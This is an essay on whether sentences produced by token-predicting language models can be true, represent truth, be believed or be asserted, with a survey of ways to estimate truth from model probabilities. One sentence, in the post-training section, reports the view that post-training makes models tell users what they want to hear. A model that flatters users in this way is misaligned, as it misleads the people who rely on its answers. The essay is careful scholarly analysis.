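# Truth in the sentences of language models trained to predict tokens

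## Sentences, propositions and the units a language model predicts

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT write their answers by running a language model repeatedly, adding one token each time. People check these answers, rely on them, and complain when they turn out to be false, much as they do with other writing. Yet engineers first train a model to predict tokens, and a token such as "the" is neither true nor false. Whether it is a mistake to call the output of such a program true or false is partly a question for the philosophy of language and partly a question about how the models work.

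### What can be true or false

In philosophy, a truth-bearer is anything that has a truth value, meaning that it is either true or false. People ordinarily describe many kinds of things this way. Raatikainen, in *Truth and Theories of Truth*, lists beliefs, judgments, declarative sentences, utterances and propositions, and notes that some may inherit their truth from others.

Sentences look like the natural candidate, but the word "sentence" can mean either a sentence type or a sentence occurrence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* gives the example of "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun" printed three times on a page. The three inscriptions are copies of one sentence type. Each copy is a sentence occurrence, and so is each speaking of the words aloud.

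If Ann, who has not eaten since yesterday, and Ben, who has just had lunch, both say "I am hungry," Ann speaks truly and Ben falsely. If sentence types were what is true or false, the same sentence type would be both. Treating occurrences as what is true or false avoids this contradiction, because each of the two occurrences has its own truth value. Truth can also depend on the time and place of an occurrence, as with "It is snowing here now."

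The view that only occurrences of sentences can be true also faces objections. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and for every order there is a sentence that describes it. People will write or speak only a small fraction of those sentences, so on this view most truths about packs of cards don't exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on this view, there would have been no truths if nobody had ever used a language. Both objections assume that truths exist before anyone states them, and a strict nominalist, a philosopher who denies that there are abstract objects, can reject that assumption.

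Most philosophers have instead appealed to propositions. The English sentence about Saturn and the Norwegian "Saturn er den sjette planeten fra solen" are different sentence types, but an astronomer who had checked the first would not need to check the second. English and Norwegian speakers who use these sentences say the same thing, and that thing is a proposition. Ann and Ben, however, use the same words to express different propositions, one about her and one about him. Propositions also do not depend on linguistic convention in the way sentences do. If English speakers had given the name "Saturn" to some other planet, the English sentence would have expressed something false, but the order of the planets and the truth about it would have been the same.

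The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that different people can believe, doubt or deny in common, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. On this definition, an occurrence of a sentence is true because the proposition it expresses is true.

Some philosophers doubt that propositions exist. A standard reply to the argument from translation is that two sentences could mean the same without a third thing that both of them mean, just as the fact that two things are red does not imply that a third thing, redness, exists. Critics also complain that nobody has a clear test for when two propositions are the same. The dispute matters less than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) points out that the usual candidates for what is true or false (interpreted sentences, propositions, beliefs, assertions) are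 all meaningful and so make some claim about how the world is. A nominalist can restate nearly everything about true propositions in terms of meaningful sentence occurrences. Both sides still need meaning, since a string of letters that means nothing is neither true nor false.

### Truth-aptness and the truth schema

A sentence is truth-apt if it is the kind of sentence that can be true or false. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Minimalism and Truth Aptness*, describe such sentences as "in the business of being either true or false". "Saturn is the second planet from the Sun" is truth-apt and false. "Who won the World Series in 1951?" and "Please close the window" are not truth-apt, because a question can be answered and a request can be complied with, but neither can be true or false. A sentence can be truth-apt even if nobody can find out whether it is true, as with "The number of grains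 of sand on Earth is even".

Declarative grammar is a good but imperfect guide to whether a sentence is truth-apt. Non-cognitivists in ethics hold that "Torturing children is wrong" expresses an attitude and is not truth-apt. Some philosophers think ordinary "if" sentences can be acceptable or unacceptable without being true or false. P. F. Strawson thought that "The present king of France is bald" expresses no proposition because there is no such king, while Bertrand Russell thought it expresses a false one. Philosophers also disagree more generally about how much a sentence needs, beyond meaning and declarative form, to be truth-apt. Few of these worries apply to a sentence about the order of the planets.

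For sentences that are truth-apt, the logician Alfred Tarski gave the best-known statement of what the word "true" does. His example is:

> "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

In "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", the quotation marks on the left form a name for a sentence, and the right side uses that sentence to talk about snow. The general pattern is "X is true if and only if p", where p stands for a sentence and X for a name of that sentence. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, Tarski (1944) used this schema as a test for definitions of truth, not as a definition itself. A definition of truth for a language is adequate if every instance of the schema follows from it. The snow example looks trivial only because both halves are in English. "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white" is informative to someone who doesn't know German.

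Tarski applied "true" to sentences for convenience. He always did so relative to a language, since the same string can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another. The simple form of the schema fits sentences whose content is the same on every occasion. For other sentences, the schema has to include the occasion. For example, "I am hungry", said by Ann at noon, is true if and only if Ann is hungry at noon.

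Philosophers who disagree about the nature of truth can mostly accept the schema. Correspondence theorists think that a relation between words and the world explains why its instances hold, while minimalists think that the instances are all there is to the concept of truth. On both views, whether a sentence occurrence is true depends on what it means and how things are. The process that produced the words matters only insofar as it affects their meaning.

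### Content and force

To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. A clause can be truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false, even if nobody asserts it. When a groundsman says "If it rains, the match is off," the clause "it rains" can be true or false, but he does not assert it.

The logician Gottlob Frege marked this difference by separating an utterance's content, which is the proposition, from its force, which is what the speaker does with the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* illustrates force with beer in a fridge: a speaker can state that there is some, ask whether there is, wish that there were, or tell someone to put some there. The question as a whole cannot be true or false, but the proposition it raises, that there is beer in the fridge, can be.

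Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, named this the Frege point and argued that elementary logic depends on it. Suppose the groundsman reasons, "If it rains, the match is off. It rains. So the match is off." He asserts "it rains" in the second step but not in the first. The argument is valid only if the clause has the same content in both places. If asserting the clause changed its content, he would be using it with two different meanings, and his conclusion would not follow.

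A second argument comes from sentences joined by "or". "The match is off or the bus is late" is true when at least one of its halves is true. Someone who asserts the whole sentence asserts neither half, so the halves must have truth values without anyone asserting them. Geach was writing against philosophers who held that a sentence has a truth value only when somebody uses it to make a statement. They could answer that each half has no truth value but would have one if someone asserted it in the same sense. Geach replies that if we can already tell what that value would be, there is no point in refusing to call the clause true or false. This seems right for clauses inside a sentence that somebody is using. The argument does not cover words that nobody uses for anything, and whether such words could be true is a separate question.

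No ordinary English expression reliably shows that a sentence is being asserted. Even "It is true that" doesn't, because a clause beginning with it can follow "if" like any other clause. Geach observes that readers of print go by a sentence's position, presuming that the writer of a non-fiction work asserts a declarative sentence that stands alone between full stops. Circumstances can defeat this presumption. Many sentences in a chat assistant's answers are declarative and stand alone in this way.

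### How a language model produces text

Suppose a user types "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). The program cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are often shorter than words, but for simplicity we treat each word here as one token. The program then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which recomputes them.

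In each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "in" takes up information from "New", "Orleans" and "is". In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can connect "it" with "class". A small neural network then processes each list separately. The lists of numbers computed at each layer are the model's activations.

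From the list for the last token at the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

> P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability that a particular token comes at place i, given all the tokens before it. In a good model "Louisiana" gets a high probability here, and "banana" a very low one. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random with the probabilities as weights, which engineers call sampling. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. With sampling, the same question can therefore lead to different answers on different runs. With either method, a sentence is the result of many choices of single tokens, none of which selects the sentence as a whole.

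Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern these computations. In the first phase, pretraining, the training program gives the model the opening of a passage, say from an encyclopedia article, and compares its prediction with the actual next token. The program then changes the weights slightly so that the model would give that token a higher probability next time. The next-token objective is to give high probability to the actual next token. Repeating this process over a body of text that can run to trillions of words produces a base model, which continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

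Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. Engineers train it further on selected pairs of prompts and responses. They also have people rate several answers to the same prompt, then adjust the model so that answers like the higher-rated ones become more probable. They usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use it for some of the grading.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the token that came next in a passage, whether or not the passage was accurate. The rewards in post-training depend on the graders. Millière and Buckner count honesty among the norms that post-training aims at, while Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as making models better at telling users what they want to hear, and both can be true of the same model.

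Philosophers used the word "token" before engineers did, and they mean something different by it. C. S. Peirce remarked in 1906, in a passage quoted in Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, that a page has about twenty *the*s on it although English has only one word "the". He called the one word a type and each of the twenty a token. A philosopher's "sentence token" is thus one occurrence of a whole sentence, a good candidate for being true or false, whereas an engineer's token is usually a fragment too small to be either. The entries in a model's vocabulary, which engineers also call tokens, are types by Peirce's standard, since "New" is a single entry however often it appears in a text. From here on, "token" has only the engineers' meaning.

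### Four claims about a model's sentences

When a woman tells her neighbour that the bridge is shut, several things are normally the case together. Her sentence is true or false. Something in her keeps track of whether the bridge is shut, she believes that it is, and she asserts it. In sincere conversation these go together so regularly that people have little reason to pull them apart. With a language model there is no such habit to lean on, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose a chat model writes "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun." Someone who takes the output seriously might be making any of these claims:

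- The sentence has a truth value. This occurrence expresses a proposition, and the proposition is true or false.
- The model represents truth internally. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such a representation as a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or marks it with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in working out what to output.
- The model believes what the sentence expresses. Some state of the model does for it what a belief does for a person, perhaps in the graded form that philosophers call a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.
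- The model asserts what the sentence expresses. It performs the act of putting the proposition forward as true, whatever that act turns out to require.

People can assert something they don't believe, as when they lie, and they can hold a belief without ever stating it. Similarly, a model might have an internal marker for truth and still lack whatever else belief requires.

Even in ordinary exchanges, the first and last claims can differ in truth value. Suppose a learner of English asks a chat model for three sentences that contain the word "planet", and one is "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun." If the words have their usual English meanings, the sentence is true. But the model has not told the learner anything about Saturn, and neither would a teacher who wrote the same sentence on the board for the same purpose. If the teacher had written "second planet" instead, a pupil could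 have pointed out that the sentence was false, but could not fairly have called the teacher a liar.

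## The argument that a token predictor cannot deal in truth

Many people who learn how a language model works conclude at once that truth has nothing to do with it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Training scores a model on the tokens it predicts.
2. Truth and falsity belong to sentences or propositions, and a token is neither.
3. A system optimized over one kind of item does not become sensitive to properties that only another kind of item has.
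4. So truth plays no part in what a language model does.

The first two steps look like plain statements of fact. The third is a general claim about optimization that people seldom state, though the argument depends mostly on it. The conclusion is vague, since it could mean that a model's sentences have no truth values, that nothing in the model keeps track of truth, or that the model believes or asserts nothing.

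### An early version

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets the answer "Neil Armstrong". He argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow those words in the vast public body of human writing, rather than who first walked on the Moon. He says the same of "Twinkle twinkle", which the program continues with "little star", and of a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. The program supplies likely words in all three cases, although for a reader the answer about Armstrong reports a fact about the world, the answer about Frodo reports a fact within a novel, and the nursery rhyme hardly reports anything.

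Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. His other example is that we can know which word follows "twinkle twinkle", but "knowing that twinkle twinkle little" makes no sense. The two kinds of knowledge do differ, but a geography teacher can have both, and she may predict what a textbook says because she knows where Burundi is. To show that a model has only knowledge of words, Shanahan needs his further claim that the mechanisms inside a bare model "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of its predictions. He argues this because a bare model has no access to anything outside text against which to check its words. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether a whole system built around a model has beliefs, although his answer for a simple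 question-answering program was no.

Readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is just a token predictor. He rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He had meant to discuss when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and he wished he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. He thinks the word fits someone who, when asked whether a pot is full, can go and look. In his view, less caution is needed as engineers add image input, web search, the ability to run code and finally a body. His position is therefore quite different from the four-step argument. A robot controlled by a language model would still predict tokens, so if the problem were a mismatch between tokens and propositions, adding a camera would not help.

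### Models without propositions

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, gives the fullest recent statement of the argument. He wants to explain hallucination, in which a model makes up a false statement and presents it as fact. He starts from a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that in these models "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", only blends of things that tend to occur together. Mácha divides the trouble in two:

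- The truth representation problem is that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, while truth pertains to propositions. Since a model has no unit that stands for a proposition, it has nothing to mark as true or false.
- The truth source problem is that no input to a model reliably marks which statements are true. Training text contains myths and outdated science, users can be mistaken or deceitful, and web searches bring in further errors.

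He regards these problems as independent. A model trained only on true sentences might still recombine their words into a false one. If its training text included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya", it might write "Nairobi is the capital of France". Conversely, a model with a perfect way of representing propositions could express every possible fact but be unable to distinguish which ones are actual. Mácha attributes what he calls confabulations, false claims that appear nowhere in the training text, to the lack of representation.

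The two problems are distinct, but confabulation is weak evidence for the first, because any learner who generalizes from a finite set of examples can make mistakes, including one who thinks in propositions. A pupil who has studied only accurate atlases may still guess wrongly about a country the atlases left out.

Mácha's better evidence comes from attempts to edit facts in models. In an experiment he cites, De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia". After they changed the answer to "Windhoek", the model also gave a lower probability to "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. Mácha concludes that models have no data structure for facts. He uses "proposition in a model" to mean a discrete, recombinable unit that has a truth value or a probability, that engineers can find and change on its own, and that training or design ties to some checkable state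 of affairs.

The Namibia experiment shows that the model lacked units of this sort, but not that it lacked any representation of the fact. Similarly, the groove of a gramophone record carries both the violin and the cello in one wavy line. No stretch of the groove belongs to the cello alone, so scratching out the cello would damage the violin. Mácha himself grants that current models represent atomic propositions, spread over a great many vectors (lists of numbers). He has shown only that the model doesn't store them separately, which is a weaker claim than the one in his title.

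Mácha also criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers, who hopes to infer a system's attitudes to propositions from its internal states and points to the middle layers as a place where models store facts. Mácha objects that post-training and fact-editing create the contents of those layers, and that such changes disturb neighbouring facts. He is wrong about the engineering, because pretraining sets the weights of the middle layers along with all the others.

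Mácha also objects to Chalmers's suggestion that predicting words as well as possible may require generally true beliefs about the world. He argues that the statistically best continuation can differ from the true one, so the best predictor needs no beliefs. The two can differ, but Chalmers was talking about what a system might need in order to find the statistically best continuation, and describing that continuation doesn't settle the question.

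Mácha also appeals to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, according to which we can interpret a creature as having beliefs only if we find most of what it believes to be true. He thinks hallucinations are too pervasive for models to meet this standard. This argument depends on how often models hallucinate, and he concedes elsewhere that following statistical patterns leads to accurate answers in many cases.

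Mácha's remedy revives logical atomism, a programme of Bertrand Russell and the early Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Wittgenstein's version, a proposition is atomic if its truth does not depend on the truth of any other atomic proposition. Mácha proposes to give each atomic proposition its own direction in the model's basic vector space, at right angles to all the others, so that engineers could change one without disturbing the rest. He calls this a speculative research programme and an idealization, and says no production system worked this way in late 2025.

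One obstacle to giving each proposition its own independent direction is that a space of 10,000 dimensions has only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another. Another is that ordinary facts aren't independent. If Saturn is the sixth planet, it is not the second, and a model that changed its record of one fact without changing the other could end up with inconsistent records. Wittgenstein gave up the search for atomic propositions because of a similar difficulty. Mácha replies that independence is only an ideal for engineers to work toward, and that a higher level of the system could manage the relations between propositions. Even if this worked, the truth source problem would remain, because reserving a direction for "Bats are blind" doesn't show whether bats are blind.

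### What the token losses add up to

It is easy to take the first step of the argument, that training scores tokens, to mean that nothing scores the sentence. A little probability theory corrects this. The probability that a model q gives to a text of three tokens is a product:

> q(x₁x₂x₃) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × q(x₃ | x₁x₂)

This is the chain rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

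> −log q(x₁x₂x₃) = −log q(x₁) − log q(x₂ | x₁) − log q(x₃ | x₁x₂)

The left side is the loss on the whole text. Each term on the right is the loss on one token, the penalty in training for giving the actual token a low probability. The equation holds for a text of any length, with one term for each token.

For the text "Bats are blind", a model might give "Bats" a probability of 1/8 as the first word, "are" 1/2 after "Bats", and "blind" 1/4 after "Bats are". Measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms, the three losses are 3, 1 and 2, which sum to 6. The probability of the whole text is 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64, so its loss is also 6. If training raises the probability of "blind" to 1/2, the text becomes twice as probable, so the loss on "blind" falls to 1 and the loss on the text falls to 5.

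Training averages this loss over many texts. If p(x) is how often a text x occurs in the data, then

> average loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

H(p), the entropy of the data, measures how unpredictable the texts are and does not depend on the model. D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for whole texts are from the data's, and it is zero only when the two agree. Minimizing the sum of the token losses therefore minimizes this divergence, which is defined over whole texts, so the claim that training optimizes only single tokens is false.

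The training objective does not include truth. Suppose that three quarters of the entries in a corpus read "Bats are blind", which is a myth, and the rest read "Bats are sighted". A model that gives "blind" a probability of 3/4 after "Bats are" has an average loss of about 0.81 bits on the next word, the lowest possible. A model with the probabilities reversed would write the truth three times out of four, but its average loss would be about 1.60 bits, and further training would push it back toward the myth. In a real corpus the surrounding words help, since a zoology textbook and a horror story treat bats differently, but the best prediction in each context is still what people write there.

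Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, greatly strengthen the point about whole texts. In their setup, a program of limited size is given the opening of a real document and k further tokens, and must tell whether those tokens come from the same document or from the model. For recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most chat models, they prove that minimizing next-token loss on a large enough network gives a model that no such program can distinguish from the data by more than a chosen small margin, on average. The required network size does not grow with the length of the documents.

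The idea behind the proof is that anyone with a successful checker could improve the model by making the passages the checker flags less probable, which would also lower the token loss. So once a slightly larger network would barely lower the loss further, no successful checker of that size can exist.

Cao and Vempala apply this to mathematics. If the training data consist of correct derivations and a small program can check them, a model trained only on next-token loss will produce correct derivations up to k tokens long, apart from the small margin. Correctness is not a property of single tokens, so this is a counterexample to the premise that a score on one kind of item cannot make a system sensitive to the properties of another. By the same guarantee, if a tenth of the derivations in the data contained mistakes, a model that made none would be easy to distinguish from the data, so training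 would push it toward making some.

These results are limited because the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, and the chain rule doesn't account for the computation needed to make each prediction. Cao and Vempala give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A person can easily produce such a text by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, and beyond some size it will fail. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also distinguishes predicting the next token of a real text, as in training, from continuing the model's own output, and gives an example to support the common suspicion that next-token predictors plan badly.

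Low loss on text is also an odd measure of knowledge. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), people were worse at predicting web text than even GPT-2-large, a small model by later standards. Skill at guessing the wording of web pages probably explains much of the models' advantage, although *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* suggests that their larger store of general knowledge may have helped.

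In post-training, by contrast, raters grade whole answers. Shanahan thinks this changes little, because the model still supplies likely words, though now the ones that raters would most approve of. But a rater can withhold approval from an answer because it is false.

### Parts, wholes and what a score can teach

The premise that tokens are neither true nor false needs a small correction. If a user asks whether Saturn is the sixth planet and the model answers "Yes", the answer may be a single token, but it expresses a proposition if any of the model's output does. A single token can also decide whether a longer answer is true. "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun" becomes false if the model picks "second" instead of "sixth".

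People who infer "the output has no truth value" directly from "tokens have no truth values" commit the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that a whole lacks a property because its parts lack it. Some inferences from parts to wholes are fine, since a wall of heavy bricks is heavy, but this one fails for truth. "Snow is white" is true, although it consists only of letters and spaces, none of which is true or false. The four-step argument avoids this mistake because it concerns what training makes a system sensitive to, not what sentences consist of. Its weakness is the premise about optimization.

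Millière and Buckner describe a related error, which they call the redescription fallacy: inferring that a model only predicts tokens because pretraining minimizes prediction error. This overlooks post-training, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of the system. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object to the word "just" in "just autocomplete" on the grounds that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen but is also worth a hundred dollars. To a sceptic who adds that text prediction fully explains everything a model does, they reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded the point, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute. This reply is too quick, because a sceptic could offer to explain only which words follow which, and leave open whether that amounts to understanding.

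The example of a typist shows more clearly what is wrong with the premise. Suppose a firm pays a typist for each correct keystroke in copies of its old account books. Most of the work takes no arithmetic, but some totals are blotted, and the surest way to type those correctly is to add up the column. A typist who can add will therefore earn more, even though the firm scores only keystrokes. But if the original bookkeeper regularly forgot to carry the one, the typist will earn most by typing the same wrong totals. Payment by the keystroke can thus reward sensitivity to a truth of arithmetic without making truth the goal.

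In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that the token-predictor objection confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He points out that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but people doing a sum are not thinking about offspring. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the objection with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection. An account of how genes get copied leaves out how organisms work, and they think that an account of how a program adds tokens leaves out the structure of the sentences it builds. The token account would not explain why a model trained for baseball questions can name the pitchers of the 1970s but cannot say how to whisk an egg.

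Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh started as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers began redesigning it for children. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues hold that its function hasn't changed because its makers never reworked it for that use. The researchers group chat models with Play-Doh, since post-training reworks a base model to answer questions.

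These comparisons refute the premise as a general rule, but they don't show that token training has made any model sensitive to truth. A mistaken belief about tigers could kill one of our ancestors, whereas pretraining penalizes a model only for mispredicting text. A more defensible premise would be that optimization makes a system sensitive to a property mainly where that sensitivity improves its score. The conclusion would then require the further claim that keeping track of truth does not help to predict text.

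Training on tokens does make models sensitive to more than tokens, at least in constructed cases. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that even very simple next-token predictors can approximate any function a computer can compute efficiently, if their training text spells out the intermediate steps, which most text does not. Millière and Buckner discuss Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from its activations, and when they altered the activations to flip a square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on a patchwork of local rules rather than one consistent map of the board. Othello is also an easy case, because a list of moves fixes the position exactly, while people's writing about the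 world mixes true reports with false ones.

### Which claims the conclusion would deny

The statement "truth plays no part in what a language model does" is correct if it means only that the next-token objective does not refer to truth, as the corpus about bats illustrates. With that meaning, it is compatible with all four claims that a person might make about a model's sentences.

Some people who say that a token predictor cannot deal in truth mean that its sentences are neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that models cannot plausibly have. Their view leads to the same conclusion, but it does not depend on token prediction, since it would apply equally to a machine whose training scored whole sentences. Mácha could not accept that the sentences are neither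 true nor false, because on his account a hallucination is a false statement.

He himself concludes that the model does not represent truth internally. This conclusion depends most on the premise about optimization, and without that premise it needs evidence from inside models. Researchers have looked for such evidence by training simple classifiers on activations.

Denying that models have beliefs is a further step. Shanahan denied that simple chatbots have beliefs, mainly because they cannot check what they say by observing the world, and a reliable internal marker for truth would not let them do so. Cappelen and Dever ascribe beliefs to ChatGPT because of how it answers questions. They doubt that studying its internal mechanisms can reveal its mental states, so the absence of a marker would probably not change their minds.

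The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, holds that a model's outputs are meaningful but are not assertions, because the norm that governs them is plausibility, not truth. Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT does aim at truth, because most of the people who wrote its training text meant to say something true, and training preserved whatever made its output resemble theirs. But the training text also includes novels and advertisements, and training rewards resemblance to those too. Pretraining alone therefore gives Borg's view some support. Whether her view holds for a chat model is less clear, because raters who mark down false answers hold its output to a standard other than plausibility.

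## How probable a sentence is and how probable it is that it is true

By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability that the model writes that sentence after a given text. This is easy to mistake for the probability that the sentence is true. If a model gives the word "rain" a probability of 0.7, that is the probability that "rain" comes next in the text, not a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

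### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model continues the words "The capital of Australia is". All the numbers in this example are invented. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.40 as the next word, "Sydney" 0.30, "the" 0.10, and other words, such as "not" and "often", a total of 0.20. The second factor in each calculation below is the combined probability of everything after the first added word, up to and including the full stop.

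| Continuation | Calculation | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 0.30 × 0.80 | 0.24 | No |
| "Canberra." | 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.20 | Yes |
| "the city of Canberra." | 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.05 | Yes |
| "Canberra, which lies between Sydney and Melbourne." | 0.40 × 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes |

The most probable next word is "Canberra", but the most probable sentence is the false one that ends in "Sydney". Writers who mention Canberra often go on to explain where it is, so a full stop is less likely after "Canberra" than after "Sydney". The long true sentence is only a twelfth as probable as the short false one. Each additional token multiplies the probability by at most 1, so longer sentences tend to be less probable whether or not they are true.

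"Canberra." and "the city of Canberra." also express the same proposition when they complete the sentence, and each gets only part of the probability that the model gives to expressing it. If every continuation that begins with a city's name presents that city as the capital, the continuations for Canberra have a total probability of 0.45 and those for Sydney 0.30. The true answer is therefore more probable than Sydney once we count propositions instead of wordings.

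Even these totals depend on the preceding text. After "Here is a common mistake in geography quizzes: The capital of Australia is", a good model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.90. A geography teacher would make the same prediction without doubting that the capital is Canberra.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found a similar gap in real models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Under certain conditions, all the models they tested gave higher probabilities to impossible sentences than to merely unlikely ones. In one example, the impossible sentence has a brake giving a car a parking ticket, and the unlikely one has an explorer doing so. Texts about cars mention brakes much more often than explorers.

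The probability a model should give a word also depends on the purpose of the text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) discusses a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 60% of the time. Writers might favour the word "heads" even more strongly, using it after "the coin landed on" in 80% of texts, and a model of those texts should give it a probability of 0.8. If a user asks the model to predict the next toss, it will be right most often by always answering "heads", which would give that answer a probability of 1. If the user asks for the chance of heads, the right answer is "60%". One model can correctly give all three numbers in these different tasks, but only 60% is the coin's chance of landing heads.

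### Asking whether a statement is true

Researchers have tried several ways to get from token probabilities to a number that concerns a proposition. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), in which a program shows the model a statement, or a question with a proposed answer, and asks whether it is true or false. The program then reads the probabilities of the possible replies instead of sampling one. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compute it as

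> P(True) = p("true" | s) / [p("true" | s) + p("false" | s)]

where s is the prompt that contains the statement and the question. If "true" has a probability of 0.45 and "false" 0.05, P(True) is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. The division removes the probability that the model gives to other replies, such as "It depends".

Haller and colleagues tested P(True) on simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics, after showing the model six examples. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small chat model, the AUROC was at least 0.96. It fell when they added typing errors, changed the word order or translated the statements into French and Spanish, and it fell further as the wording became less probable for the model. So P(True) partly depends on how probable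 a sentence's wording is, although it was meant to avoid this.

In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) got weaker results with similar statements in eight languages. In English, the plain probability of "true" had an AUROC of 0.62, and dividing it by the combined probability of "true" and "false" raised the AUROC to 0.74. The two experiments used different prompts and test sets, so we can't tell how much of the gap from 0.96 comes from the six examples.

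The deeper weakness of P(True) is that "true" is itself a token, so its probability depends on how people and post-training data use the word when answering whether a statement is true. If a myth is common enough, the model may give a high probability to "true" after it for the same reason it gives one to the myth.

Srey and colleagues reverse the question. They compare how probable the model finds a statement y after a text that announces a true statement with how probable it finds y after a text that announces a false one:

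> evidence = log p(y | "true statement") − log p(y | "false statement")

If true and false statements are equally common beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y is true as 1 / (1 + e^(−evidence)). For example, if the two probabilities were 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 1 × 10⁻⁸, the odds would be 3 to 1 and the probability of truth 0.75. Both numbers are tiny because any particular sentence is improbable. A rare word or extra length lowers both, and the subtraction removes much of that effect. In practice, Srey and colleagues divide the evidence by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of announcements.

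The comparison had an AUROC of 0.78 in English, the best of the ten methods tested, but only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. The sentence's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.73 in English. A statement's probability can therefore be useful evidence of whether it is true, at least in a collection of statements that are alike in form.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Another approach lets the model answer many times and groups the answers that mean the same. The probability of a meaning m is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings z that express it:

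> P(m | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every z that means m

where x is the question. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used such groups to detect hallucinations. They calculated semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

> H(x) = −Σ P(m | x) log₂ P(m | x)

Nobody can list every wording, so in practice a program samples some answers and counts how many have each meaning. If seven out of ten answers about Australia's capital name Canberra in various wordings, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the entropy is about 1.16 bits. The entropy is 0 if all ten name Canberra, but also if all ten name Sydney. Semantic entropy can therefore detect when a model makes up a different answer each time, but not when it repeats the same mistake.

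The largest group's share of the answers is a closely related measure of confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether this share is calibrated, meaning that among questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers, that group is right about 70% of the time. They took 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question from models of many sizes, and used another language model to group answers that were not simply numbers. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases, whether they answered in a word or a full sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones.

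Nobody had trained these models to be calibrated over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result with an argument similar to the one Cao and Vempala use for whole texts. If a model gives its most probable answer 70% of the probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, then lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would lower the next-token loss. Training should produce this improvement if it is easy to learn. But to make it, the model must have some estimate of its answer before it chooses the first word.

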